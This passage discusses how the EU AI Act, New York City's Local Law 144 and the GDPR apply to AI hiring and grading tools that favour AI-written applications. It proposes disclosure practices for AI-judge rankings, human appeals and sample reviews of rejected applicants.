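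Article 10 of the Act requires developers to examine their training and test data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. A preference for ChatGPT's phrasing doesn't obviously qualify, because using a particular writing tool isn't a protected characteristic. It could still amount to indirect discrimination if, for example, older applicants used such tools less and the employer couldn't justify the effect on them.

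The Act's other duties don't depend on who is harmed. A high-risk system must be appropriately accurate, and a person must be able to oversee it and override its output. A screening program that rewards wording over qualifications could fail the accuracy requirement, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy, so it is hard to say how much style bias is too much.

New York City's Local Law 144 is narrower. An employer that relies heavily on an automated hiring tool must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates who live in the city. The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by whether candidates used AI to write their applications.

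Suppose a tool selects 60% of applicants with AI-written résumés and 20% of the rest. If half the men and half the women use AI, the tool selects 40% of each, and the audit shows no difference between the sexes. If 70% of men and 40% of women use it, the tool selects 48% of men and 36% of women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% that US regulators have traditionally treated as a warning sign. So the audit can detect a style bias only when AI use differs between the groups it compares. Even then, the law requires the employer to publish the result but doesn't require it to stop using the tool.

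### What to disclose, and when to allow an appeal

Anyone who publishes a ranking made by AI judges should name the judges and their versions. They should also say whether any judge graded its own or a related model's answers, and whether the judges could see which model wrote each answer. The most useful figures would be error rates from a human check, given separately for the judge's own answers and for all others, and the ranking recalculated without judges that graded their own or a related model's answers. Publishing every verdict would let outsiders do these calculations themselves.

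Employers and schools should tell applicants that a model will read their work, which parts it will see and whether they may use AI to write it. It is less clear that they should name the model, because applicants could then use the same one to write their applications. An employer could instead give the model's name to an independent auditor and publish the results of a test that compares human-written and AI-written versions of the same application.

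People should be able to appeal to a human when a machine largely made a decision that could deny them something important, such as a job, a university place or a qualification. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have serious effects. When such a decision is allowed on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An employer who approves a model's shortlist without reading the applications may be in a similar position.

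The person who hears an appeal should read the original work before seeing the model's score, and must have the power to change the outcome. For a low-stakes verdict, such as a writing tool's score for a draft, the user only needs to be able to ignore it.

Appeals can't catch every mistake, because applicants rarely know why they were rejected or how the others were scored. Employers should also read a random sample of the applications the model rejected. Reading 50 at ten minutes each takes about eight hours. If one rejected applicant in 20 deserved an interview, a sample of that size has a 92% chance of including at least one.
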